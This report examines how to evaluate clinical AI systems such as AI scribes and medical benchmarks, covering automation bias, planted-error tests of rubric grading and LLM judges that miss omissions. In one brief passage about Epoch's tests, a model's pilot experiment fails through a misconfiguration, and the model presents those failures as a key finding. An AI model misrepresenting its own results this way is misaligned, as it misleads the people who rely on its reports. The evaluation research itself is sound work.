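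Automatic measurement would help with failures that are visible in the record, such as a prescription that contradicts a recorded allergy, but not with the penicillin omission, because the allergy would be missing from the record. The system would need the recording or transcript of the original consultation to find that error, and somebody would have to decide how long to keep these and who could search them.

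### Layers of defence

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other, assume that errors will happen and ask why nothing stopped them. The psychologist James Reason described an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a doctor overlooking an omission. Others are latent conditions that managers or designers created earlier, such as a screen that hides the allergy section.

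Four defences might protect the patient in the penicillin example. The GP checks the draft, the prescribing software warns about recorded allergies, the pharmacist asks about allergies, and the patient may recognise amoxicillin as a penicillin. Suppose, with invented figures, that these miss the problem 30%, 10%, 50% and 50% of the time. If they fail independently, the drug gets through in

$$0.30 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.75\%$$

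of cases. But the software can only warn about an allergy that is in the record. If the GP misses the omission, the software will always miss it too, so the figure becomes 0.30 × 1 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 7.5%, ten times higher. An organisation that counts its defences without asking what each one relies on can think it is much safer than it is.

This also affects how a team should grade harm. An omitted allergy disables a later check, while a misspelled drug name usually leaves the later checks working, and a pharmacist will probably query it. Reviewers who see only the note can't tell which errors disable later checks unless someone explains how the rest of the practice uses the note.

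Reason's model is better at explaining an accident afterwards than at finding holes beforehand. The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), which Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced in 2006, gives investigators a list of places to look. It treats work as a system of five interacting elements that together shape how people carry out a process, and so affect the outcome for patients and staff. Applied to the GP's check of the draft, it might suggest the following:

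| Element | Why the GP might miss the omission |
|---|---|
| Person | Weeks of good drafts have made the GP less careful |
| Tasks | There are 30 notes to check in a day |
| Tools and technology | The screen shows the draft without the transcript |
| Organisation | The practice shortened appointments when it bought the scribe |
| Physical environment | The GP checks notes at a busy shared desk |

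The elements also affect one another. For example, showing the transcript beside the draft would help only if the GP had time to read it. These reasons are only possibilities, and an investigator would have to watch or interview the GP to learn which applied.

### Checking as policy describes it and as people do it

Human factors researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is what managers and procedures assume people do, from work as done. Erik Hollnagel popularised the distinction. People often depart from a procedure to do the job safely in conditions its writers did not foresee, so a gap between the two is not always a fault.

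In the work as imagined, a clinician carefully reads each draft from an AI scribe, corrects it and signs it. Suppose a GP sees 30 patients a day and each draft is 400 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading the drafts once takes 50 minutes, before any corrections. A GP who only has time for this at the end of the day will be checking the morning's notes from memory about eight hours later, when omissions will be especially easy to miss.

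Healthwatch mentions a study of nine NHS services in London in which scribes shortened appointments and allowed services to see more patients. If the time saved goes into extra appointments, clinicians will have more drafts to check and no extra time to check them. An observer could see whether this happens by sitting with clinicians while they sign notes. The software's logs could also show how long each draft was open and how long after the appointment the clinician signed it, though a draft can be open without anyone reading it.

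An output taxonomy cannot show how checking failed. If a draft note omits an allergy, a GP might sign it without opening it, read it and miss the omission, notice the omission but dismiss the allergy as an unimportant childhood rash, or correct the note after a letter with the same omission has already gone to a hospital. A review of drafts would record all four cases as the same error, but they need different remedies. More reading time would help the GP who missed the omission, but not the one who corrected the note after the letter was sent.

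### How often doctors miss errors in AI drafts

Ratwani has described simulations in which physicians replied to patients' messages using an AI draft that contained an error. About 75% of the physicians missed the error. He attributes this to the fact that people are generally poor at staying vigilant for long periods, and concludes that having a physician read the draft is not always a reliable safeguard.

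A miss rate that high would raise some of the earlier estimates of harm. The estimate for the live scribe pilot was about one seriously harmed patient per 9,400 notes, based on the assumption that physicians correct 90% of potentially serious errors. If they corrected only 25%, the estimate would be about one per 1,260 notes.

Doctors may catch more errors in drafted notes than in drafted messages, because they were at the appointment and can compare the note with what they remember. A doctor who answers a message may never have met the patient. There is also no figure to compare the 75% with, such as how many errors the same doctors would have missed in a colleague's draft or made in replies they wrote themselves.

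Training does not seem to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, lost 14 to 18 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations. The trial concerned diagnosis rather than documents, but it shows that a wrong output can make a doctor perform worse than they would have alone.

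### Whether doctors and models fail on the same cases

A second reader is useful only if it catches mistakes the first one makes. Amoei and colleagues therefore argue that, before buying a system, hospitals should measure whether clinicians and models err on the same cases. In their proposed audit, a clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The model then works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard they chose beforehand. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

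In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician's overall error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

$$0.095 \times 0.075 = 0.71\%$$

of cases. The observed figure is 1.5%, about twice as high. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if the overlap is more than, for example, 1.2 times what independence would predict, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

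That threshold may be too strict, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 10% of cases are hard. The clinician gets 50% of these wrong and the model 30%, and each gets 5% of the other cases wrong. Their overall error rates are again 9.5% and 7.5%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both will be wrong in

$$0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1.7\%$$

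of cases, 2.4 times the prediction. Amoei and colleagues recognise that hard cases produce this effect and recommend reporting the results separately for different kinds of case. However, a hospital can only do so if it can tell in advance which cases are hard.

A system that fails the test might still be worth having. In the original example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be right in about 88 of them. That difference is only eight cases in 1,000, so it probably matters less than whether the clinician would accept the model's answer in those 80 cases and reject it in the 60 where only the model is wrong. Finding that out would require clinicians to repeat the audit with the model's answers in front of them, which Amoei and colleagues also recommend.

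The audit would also be expensive. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and model whose errors really were independent would pass the 1.2 threshold in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the audit after each major update. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has yet published such an audit from a hospital's own cases.

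They also recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, so that neither influences the other. They cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.

This order of work doesn't suit an AI scribe, because a doctor who has already written a note doesn't need a draft. But a hospital could use it for a sample of consultations. The doctor would write a note without seeing the scribe's, and reviewers would check both against the recording. This would show how often both leave out the same thing and whether scribes make more errors than doctors, which Healthwatch could not determine.

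The penicillin remark could easily be one of those shared omissions. If the GP was busy with the stethoscope and missed the remark, they would not notice its absence even if they read the draft carefully.

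## What expert review finds that benchmark scores miss

Expert review is only worth doing if it finds failures that a benchmark score wouldn't show, because it takes clinicians away from patients and they often disagree with each other. A benchmark can score a new model quickly and gives much the same result whoever runs it.

### What a question fixes in advance

Suppose an exam-style question describes a woman with a chest infection who got a rash from penicillin as a child, and asks which of four antibiotics she should take. The correct option is doxycycline, and two models that pick it get the same mark even if they would behave differently in a clinic.

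Whoever writes a medical benchmark question does much of the GP's work in advance. They include the patient's allergy, leave out the small talk, make one option clearly best, avoid anything that varies between hospitals, and reduce the consultation to a single decision. As a result, at least five kinds of failure can't affect the score.

One is omission. The question supplies every relevant fact, so the model has no opportunity to lose one.

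Benchmark questions also supply all the information needed to answer, so their scores don't reveal premature action. In a clinic, asking about the patient's other medicines before choosing an answer might well be the safer response. On the benchmark, a model that asked would get no marks, while random guessing among four options would score 25% on average.

A benchmark that scores single decisions can't show whether a model would take the correct steps in an unsafe order. When a patient switches from warfarin to apixaban, another drug that prevents clots, the only safe order is to stop the warfarin, wait until a blood test shows that its effect has worn off enough, and then start the apixaban. If a question asks only which drug should replace warfarin, a model that answers correctly would get full marks even if it would have started the apixaban without waiting.

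Scoring against an answer key also misses errors in provenance, meaning where information came from. A note might give the right dose but credit it to a hospital letter that doesn't exist, and nobody would notice until they needed the letter.

Benchmarks miss local customs because they use one answer key for everyone. In the NHS medication-review study, for example, the model was wrong about how GPs combine two sizes of tablet to make up a dose of ramipril. Exam questions don't usually cover how GPs in a particular country do this.

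An examiner could write a question about any of these, such as "What should the doctor check before starting apixaban?" But the question includes a hint that something needs checking, and the model gets no such hint at work. Knowing a rule and applying it unprompted are different abilities. In the NHS study, the model made the ramipril error even though its instructions contained the relevant rule. It flagged every patient who had a problem, but handled fewer than half of all patients fully correctly.

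### Planting errors to test rubrics

Rubric benchmarks have no answer options, and their criteria can cover almost anything, so they could in principle detect all five kinds of failure. Farrow and colleagues tested rubric scoring by planting errors in answers and checking whether the scores fell.

They used three benchmarks. HealthBench contains health conversations, mostly of the kind patients have. HealthBench Professional contains clinicians' own queries. LiveMedBench collects cases from online medical consultations and keeps adding new ones, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The experiment had five steps:

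1. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, answered the questions.
2. Two other models independently decided which of the 13 error types could apply to each answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions medication. The researchers went ahead only where both models agreed.
3. Another model inserted one error and left the rest of the answer alone. It worked without reference to the rubric.
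4. Software checked that the edit was small enough, and a further model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment.
5. The benchmark's usual grading model scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric, one criterion at a time.

Most of the scores didn't change:

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered version scored higher |
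|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

In the researchers' main illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose was indistinguishable by score from the safe original.

The last column suggests that even the 31.1% overstates how often the rubric detected the error. An added error should rarely make an answer better, so many of the altered version's wins are probably noise, where the grader judged the same criterion differently on two occasions. Such noise should favour the original about as often. Subtracting the altered version's wins from the original's leaves about 20% of pairs on HealthBench in which the rubric detected the error, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional. This correction is rough, since some altered answers may have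 gained marks for a legitimate reason, such as an invented citation that met a criterion about giving evidence.

The researchers' own summary measure, the paired AUROC, counts ties in much the same way. It is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paired AUROC was 0.599 for HealthBench, 0.544 for LiveMedBench and 0.516 for HealthBench Professional.

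HealthBench Professional averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, which probably explains much of the difference. With two criteria, most of an answer's content doesn't affect its score.

### Which errors the scores missed

Scores depended heavily on the type of error. The table gives the HealthBench results beside the verdicts of clinicians who reviewed a sample of the planted errors:

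| Planted error | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Reviews saying it could change diagnosis or management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advising a patient to wait when they need care) | 55 | 72.8% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Treatment error | 233 | 60.5% | 34.0% | 94.4% |
| Missed contraindication | 44 | 56.7% | 38.7% | 94.4% |
| Over-triage | 103 | 46.6% | 41.8% | 72.2% |
| Omission | 226 | 33.6% | 55.8% | 94.4% |
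| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 31.3% | 56.0% | 77.8% |
| Overgeneralisation | 211 | 20.3% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Dosage error | 146 | 19.9% | 68.5% | 100% |
| Additional diagnosis | 42 | 19.0% | 66.8% | 72.2% |
| Evidence fabrication | 436 | 18.8% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| Overconfidence | 73 | 17.8% | 72.6% | 66.7% |
| Threshold error (such as a wrong blood-pressure target) | 228 | 15.8% | 71.9% | 100% |
| Failure to seek information | 6 | 0% | 67.0% | 55.6% |

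The planted errors were not a natural mix, and more than a fifth were fabricated evidence. But weighting all 13 error types equally would barely change the overall result, with the original scoring higher in about 32% of pairs and tying in about 56%.

Clinicians thought that every dosage error, threshold error and case of under-triage in their sample could change a patient's care. Rubric scores fell for most cases of under-triage but for few of the dosage and threshold errors. The difference seems to depend on whether the rubric's writer could predict where the error would be, since the seriousness of the errors doesn't explain it. Someone writing criteria for a question about chest pain will almost certainly include "tells the patient to seek urgent care", but they can't know which drugs an answer will mention. If it mentions five, each with a dose, a frequency, a duration and a daily maximum,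 there are 20 numbers that could be wrong, which is more than the number of criteria in the average HealthBench rubric.

Omissions lowered the score more often than most types of addition did, because rubrics give marks for including things. Even so, more than half of the omissions left the score unchanged.

A smaller experiment by Farrow and colleagues supports this explanation. They used three rubrics, ranging from generic to highly specific, to score a correct answer and a convincing wrong one for each of 490 medical questions. With the generic rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. Specific rubrics reduced the differences between graders because they listed the facts to check. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubric, ties on the hardest questions rose from 3.6% to 39%, and the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662.

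The model that wrote that rubric had access to the passage containing the correct answer, which is rarely the case when rubrics are written for real questions. A simple program that checked whether the passage supported each answer did nearly as well as the rubric.

The main result calls for some caution because the errors were artificial, and a model's own errors might be easier or harder to catch. The researchers also did not verify that the original answers were correct, so some pairs may compare one error with two. Neither problem seems big enough to justify the scores, because adding a dangerous dose makes an answer worse even if the error is artificial or the original answer was already wrong. Changing the grader did not help much either, as ties remained the most common outcome when the researchers regraded a set of HealthBench answers with each of two newer models.

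### Whether the planted errors mattered

Unchanged scores would be reasonable if the errors were trivial, so Farrow and colleagues asked five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist to review 117 HealthBench pairs. Two people judged each pair independently. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

The percentage is a share of reviews, not of errors. The two reviewers agreed on 81 pairs and disagreed on 36. Given the total number of "yes" answers, both must have said yes to about 76 pairs (65%) and no to about five. The share of planted errors that mattered was therefore 96% if one yes is enough, or 65% if both reviewers must say yes.

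Most of the disagreement involved four types of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. Reviewers agreed on only 36% of the pairs with these errors, compared with 84% of the pairs with other errors. One altered answer, about hair transplants, cited an invented registry of 15,000 cases for a correct survival figure. A physiotherapist thought this was unethical but unlikely to change the patient's care. A doctor thought it might make the patient more willing to consent. Both understood the error but disagreed about what a patient would do next. This is another provenance problem, and it is hard to grade because the harm depends on whether someone trusts the source.

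The setup may have encouraged reviewers to say yes. They saw both versions with the altered passage highlighted, and the sample included no harmless edits to check whether they were agreeing out of habit. Including a few would have made the 80.3% figure more convincing. The possible bias hardly matters for some errors. When a model replaced ibuprofen with aspirin in advice about a child's ear infection, both reviewers recognised the danger, and one named Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness linked to aspirin in children.

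### What extra criteria and fact-checking recovered

To catch the errors that the rubric missed, Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for each error type in their taxonomy and tested the criteria on part of HealthBench. The new criteria detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors. For fabricated evidence, this is a large improvement.

The improvement is partly an artefact of the test, though, because the new criteria listed the exact kinds of error to look for and every altered answer contained one. The criteria also produced false alarms, with the grader often marking real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended. A team that adopts such criteria should try them on answers without errors before trusting the results.

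The researchers also tested a program that split an answer into claims, searched for evidence on each, and flagged any claim the evidence did not support. They ran it on 380 pairs whose rubric scores had tied, which meant the scores had missed the planted errors. The program picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall.

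But the program also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Suppose one answer in ten contains a serious error. Out of 1,000 answers, the program would catch the error in about 78 of the 100 faulty ones and flag about 500 of the other 900. A clinician would have to review nearly 600 answers to find those 78. Some of the extra flags may have pointed to real mistakes by o3, but nobody checked.

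Developers also use rubric scores to train models, so an error that the rubric doesn't penalize may go uncorrected in training as well as in testing. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Even a flawless answer key can't show how a model reached its answer. Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 about real cancer notes and had it write out its reasoning step by step (*Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*). GPT-4 is now far out of date, so its error rates don't describe current models, but the comparison between answers and reasoning still applies.

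Two annotators read 150 responses, marked the first step in each that departed from valid clinical reasoning, and grouped these errors into a taxonomy. The taxonomy has two domains, comprehension and reasoning, with nine specific types of error, such as anchoring bias, in which the model gives one piece of information too much weight. The researchers then applied the taxonomy to 600 responses about 40 breast and pancreatic cancer notes and 822 responses about 24 prostate cancer notes.

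GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of responses, and 85.4% of those errors were reasoning failures. In the prostate cancer notes, it did better on average at the harder task of drawing conclusions than at extracting information. Between 20% and 27% of its extraction responses contained an error.

The category most relevant to benchmarks is premature closure, which the researchers define as reaching an appropriate answer without enough evidence. A multiple-choice test would mark that response correct, but the same reasoning could produce a wrong answer for another patient whose missing test result is abnormal.

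Clinicians also rated the model's recommendations for prostate cancer without seeing the error labels. Recommendations with reasoning errors were more likely to depart from US national guidelines and got lower ratings for their likely effect on patients. Anchoring bias, confirmation bias and stark omission were especially common in potentially harmful recommendations. Some of this association is inevitable, because an annotator who sees a bad recommendation has good reason to look for a bad step before it. The study had no benchmark based on the same notes, so it can't show how far a benchmark score would have overstated GPT-4's safety.

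The labels for why a model failed, such as anchoring bias and confirmation bias, may also be wrong. Annotators inferred them from the reasoning the model wrote out, which may not be what produced the answer. Agreement between annotators was high (kappa of at least 0.85), but they could still have agreed on the wrong cause.

The list of error types may also be incomplete. The researchers stopped developing it after 25 responses in a row needed no new code, but at the error rate in the later set of 600, only about seven of those 25 would have contained an error.

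### Similar scores and different work

The research group Epoch AI can compare benchmarks with expert judgement directly, because it publishes an index that combines many benchmarks and also tests models on its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

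That month's two leading models scored about the same in expert review and on the index. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Their index scores were 164 and 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

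In November, the index and hand grading disagreed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions of both models. They roughly tied on the index, but in hand grading Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

If the November round also had 11 equally weighted tasks, Fable 5.2's 17-point lead is equivalent to doing just under two tasks perfectly that GPT-6.2 Astra failed completely. A different choice of tasks could easily have widened or closed the gap.

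A more detailed benchmark might also have predicted part of the difference. In Lee's breakdown of the October models, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 in software engineering. An overall index averages these scores, so an employer whose work is closer to one field than the other would learn more from the score for that field.

The graders' findings from reading the work are more useful than the gap itself. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 failed to follow local custom. It had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed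 a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues also warn against reading 65% as meaning that a job is nearly two-thirds finished, because every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. If a task has ten criteria and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82% per criterion, that rises to about 14%. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can meet most criteria on average and still produce almost no usable work.

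Epoch's graders also used a rubric, so the study doesn't compare rubric grading with expert judgment. The rubric described what colleagues expect of each other, and people who do the job decided whether the output met it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. This was sensible for finding remaining weaknesses, but the averages therefore understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

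### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are cheap to run once they exist. Farrow and colleagues spent $1,136 on hosted models to generate, alter and grade nearly 14,000 pairs of answers, or about eight cents a pair. In the peer-review study, scientists spent an average of nine and a half minutes rating each criticism of a research paper, which would cost $9.50 at a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour.

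Benchmarks are cheap to run, so they can use samples large enough to measure small differences. A model that gets 90% of MedQA's 1,273 questions right has a margin of error of about ±1.6 percentage points. If clinicians read 100 of an AI scribe's notes and find 90 of them acceptable, the margin is about ±6 points, not counting any disagreement between the clinicians. Someone choosing between two similar models may learn more from the benchmark, provided it tests something close to the job.

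Everyone can also use the same benchmark questions. A developer can rerun last year's model on them, so a change of reviewers or patients can't explain a difference in scores.

Benchmarks can also draw on expertise. HealthBench's conversations and criteria came from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and 190 physicians contributed to HealthBench Professional. The physicians give their judgement before the model answers, and developers can then reuse it thousands of times. The weakness that Farrow and colleagues found is specific to this arrangement, because the physicians had to guess what would go wrong.

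Repeatable results can still be wrong, because a flawed question gives every model the same wrong mark on every run. In its October round of benchmark reviews, Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and it could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them was public.

Benchmarks are also better at showing whether the model is to blame. In live use, a failure may start with the information the model receives, as with the woman in the NHS study whose insulin was missing from her GP record. A reviewer who sees only the output could easily blame the model for the whole failure. A benchmark gives each model the same complete input, so any fault is in either the model or the question.

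When review teams find a failure that might come from missing information, they can supply the information and run the case again. If the failure goes away, the hospital needs to fix the connection to its records. If the model still recommends starting insulin when its input includes the hospital's prescription for it, the problem is in the model.

### Which failures a better benchmark could include

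A benchmark can detect a failure if someone can describe it in advance and give the grader enough evidence to recognise it. Most failures that exam questions leave out meet both conditions.

Omissions are probably the easiest failures to test for. A team could record consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy at an awkward moment, then check whether each scribe's note includes it. Testing for premature action takes a little more thought, because the benchmark has to withhold important information and give credit for asking for it. HealthBench provides little evidence on this. Farrow and colleagues could make only six answers fail to seek information, probably because few of the original answers contained a request for information that the model could remove.

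To test provenance, the benchmark could require the model to identify the passage that supports each statement, and a grader could then look it up. This works when the source is a transcript or a record, but it is harder when the source is the whole medical literature, as the false alarms about recent studies showed.

Detecting unsafe ordering requires a record of what the model did at each step. *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted to compare models, tests agents on long tasks in business software, including customer service and human resources. Claude Fable 5 led at launch with 51%. The grading depends on the final state of the databases. An agent might pay a customer a refund and only afterwards check whether the customer was entitled to it. If so, the databases could end up the same as if the agent had checked first, and the agent would pass. Acting in the same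 order could later lead it to refund a customer who was not entitled. A developer could catch this by listing which steps must come before others and comparing the list with a log of the agent's actions.

Local custom is harder to test because each workplace has its own. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from companies' private code, where the agent has to follow each company's own rules. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts across ten tasks. Because the code is private, models are also unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Still, doing well under one company's conventions is weak evidence of doing well under another's, and code can pass every test while breaking a convention that no test covers. A hospital could similarly turn its own prescribing rules into test cases.

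A benchmark can have people judge whole pieces of work when criteria are too hard to write. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects such as architecture and video. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. This score measures usable work more accurately than an average of criteria does, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the other 84% of projects. A developer would need the evaluators' comments to find out.

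Some failures will not appear in any benchmark until somebody has watched the system in use. A rubric writer would probably not think to check whether an AI scribe records a splint that the clinician proposed and immediately withdrew, or whether it follows the staff's unwritten working habits. Once a reviewer has found either kind of error, writing a test for it takes a few minutes. Whether a busy GP notices the error is a separate question, because it depends on the GP as well as the note.

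Observation is also the only way to find out how often a failure occurs in practice. Suppose a benchmark shows that a scribe drops 20% of allergies that patients mention in passing. If patients do this in 5% of consultations, 1% of the scribe's notes will lack an allergy for this reason, but if they do it in 0.5%, only 0.1% will. The benchmark's designers chose how many test consultations would include such a remark, so finding the true frequency requires listening to real consultations.

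## How a taxonomy becomes an automated check

AI scribes now produce far more notes than experts could review. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million appointments a week. At five minutes a note, checking them all would take about 2,000 people working full time. Teams therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output for failures, and reserve the experts' time for building and testing the judge.

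### From a category to a question

Turning a category such as omitted allergies into a check takes five steps:

1. Choose a category. Omitted allergies are a good choice because they are dangerous and the transcript contains the evidence. "Poor clinical reasoning" is a bad choice because two doctors could read the same note and disagree.
2. State a question that has a definite answer. "Is the allergy information adequate?" leaves too much to opinion. "Did anyone mention an allergy or drug reaction that the note does not record?" is much better.
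3. Fix the unit. The judge could give one verdict per note or one per allergy mentioned. With one per allergy, a note from a consultation where nobody mentioned an allergy doesn't count as a pass.
4. Require quoted evidence. The judge copies out the relevant line of the transcript before giving its verdict, so that a person can check it.
5. Validate the judge against expert labels. Experts label a sample of notes without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team compares the two.

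The comparison gives two main figures, recall (also called sensitivity) and precision. Suppose experts find 20 omitted allergies and the judge flags 30, 15 of them correctly. The judge's recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its precision is 15/30, or 50%.

### Complaints that a judge cannot grade

Users' complaints can be a source of questions, but many are too vague for step 2. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by filtering in *From Feedback to Checklists*. Most of them worked for Abridge, and they used doctors' comments on notes from the company's scribe. A language model processed about 7,700 comments on the assessment and plan, the section that gives the diagnosis and the next steps, and generated 97 candidate yes-or-no questions.

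The researchers merged duplicates and dropped any question that didn't apply to every appointment or that required reading another section, which left 50. For each question, they then took ten notes that passed, had a model rewrite them so that they should fail, and checked whether the judge failed them. They kept the 40 questions for which the judge failed at least 70% of the rewritten notes. From these they chose a final 25 that covered the comments with little overlap. One rejected question was whether the section avoided "unnecessary and speculative language". The researchers did not verify the rewrites, so they may have rejected some questions because the rewrites were poor.

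Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, argue that this kind of filter discards too much. All seven work for Suki, which also sells an AI scribe, so they have an interest in the answer. They collected a year of feedback from live use, with 10,801 rated notes and 3,496 comments, and used keywords to sort the unfavourable comments of 480 users:

| Type of complaint | Share, weighted by user |
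|---|---|
| Several questions in one (mostly misplaced text, at 10.0%) | 14.3% |
| A single issue that a judge can grade, sometimes with an extra tool | 14.4% |
| Not about the note, such as a software problem | 6.8% |
| A personal preference | 0.1% |
| Unclassified | 64.5% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a filter like Zhou and colleagues' would discard about half of the defects that users report. But that estimate covers only the defects that keywords could identify, and nearly two-thirds of the complaints were unclassified. They also didn't run the filter on their own complaints. Zhou and colleagues' final checklist still includes questions about misplaced text, such as whether conclusions appear in the assessment and plan instead of the patient's history, so the filter removed some versions of this complaint but kept others.

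Gupta and colleagues' alternative is to split a vague complaint into questions that a judge can answer, which they call objectification. For misplaced text, they wrote four checks, each with a direction:

- a diagnosis or plan that appears in the patient's history
- the patient's history appearing in the assessment and plan
- something the patient reported appearing under the physical examination
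- test results appearing under the physical examination

Each check has its own rules. For example, a definite diagnosis in the history is a violation, but a quotation from the patient is not.

Other complaints became checkable when the unit being judged changed. Zhou and colleagues had dropped a question about whether the plan covered every chronic condition discussed, because some patients have none. Gupta and colleagues' judge instead checks, for each fact in the consultation, whether the note wrongly left it out. This check always applies because every consultation contains facts.

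### Planted defects and the ones clinicians mark

To test the judges, Gupta and colleagues planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in 40 notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of consultations with reference notes. The judges' recall had a median of 0.95 and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. Standard measures of similarity to the original note fell by at most 0.037, because moving a sentence to the wrong section changes almost none of the words.

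A simpler approach would be to give the judge the complaint as users put it. When asked only about "Content is in the wrong section of the note", the same model found all 126 planted sentences used in this comparison, while the directional checks found 109. But it also flagged 28 of the 40 original notes (70%), compared with 2% to 26% for each directional check. Half of the passages it flagged in those notes were of kinds the directional rules allow.

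The directional checks also had more detailed instructions, which accounted for much of the difference. When both versions had the same rules and examples, each directional check still raised fewer false alarms on average. But together they flagged 47% of the original notes, compared with 38% for the single broad question. Splitting the complaint therefore helps a developer find out what went wrong, but the broad question is better for deciding which notes need a second look.

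The directional checks did far worse on misplaced text that clinicians had marked, with a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.13. Gupta and colleagues present this as evidence about defects in live use, but according to their appendix, the labels cover 46 sentences in 16 of the public reference notes. At those rates, the checks would have raised about 25 flags, six of them correct.

Most of the gap comes from what the checks cover. In 32 of the 46 sentences, the clinician objected that text in the plan belonged in the assessment. The checks treat the assessment and plan as one section, so they could have found at most 14 of the 46, or 30%. The planted defects were all ones that the checks described. High recall on them shows that a judge can recognise the errors its instructions describe, but not that the instructions describe what clinicians object to. A better model running the same checks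 would not have found the other 32 sentences, but a fifth check for assessment text placed in the plan might have.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the judges' findings with the ratings, from 1 to 5, that doctors had given 1,446 notes. Notes with more defects got lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.15, so defects accounted for about 2% of the variation in how the notes ranked. Notes with the top rating still left out about 21% of the facts. In notes where the doctor had complained of an omission, the judge found 27% of facts missing, only slightly more than the 25% in other notes. Doctors may not notice most omissions, or may care more about layout, or the judge may be wrong. The ratings are a poor way to validate a judge because they can't distinguish between these explanations.

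Expert labels are better, but they also contain errors. Clinicians first marked 44 sentences in the 40 reference notes as hallucinations. After an adjudicator reviewed every disagreement with the judge, the total rose to 102. The clinicians had probably missed some real errors, but the adjudicator could see the judge's verdicts and may have been influenced by them. When a second clinician independently relabelled ten of the notes, agreement on hallucinations was only moderate (kappa 0.41).

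### Why omissions are harder to check than fabrications

An automated judge can check for an invented drug by searching the transcript for each drug named in the note. Omitted information isn't in the note to look up, so the judge has to read the whole transcript and decide what the note should have included.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also produced the scribe census, tested whether LLM judges detect omissions as well as they detect other errors. They built 495 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. The error was an omission in 293 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. They tried eight versions of a judge and counted how often the faulty copy got the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 79% to 94% on additions and alterations, but only 50%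 to 63% on omissions.

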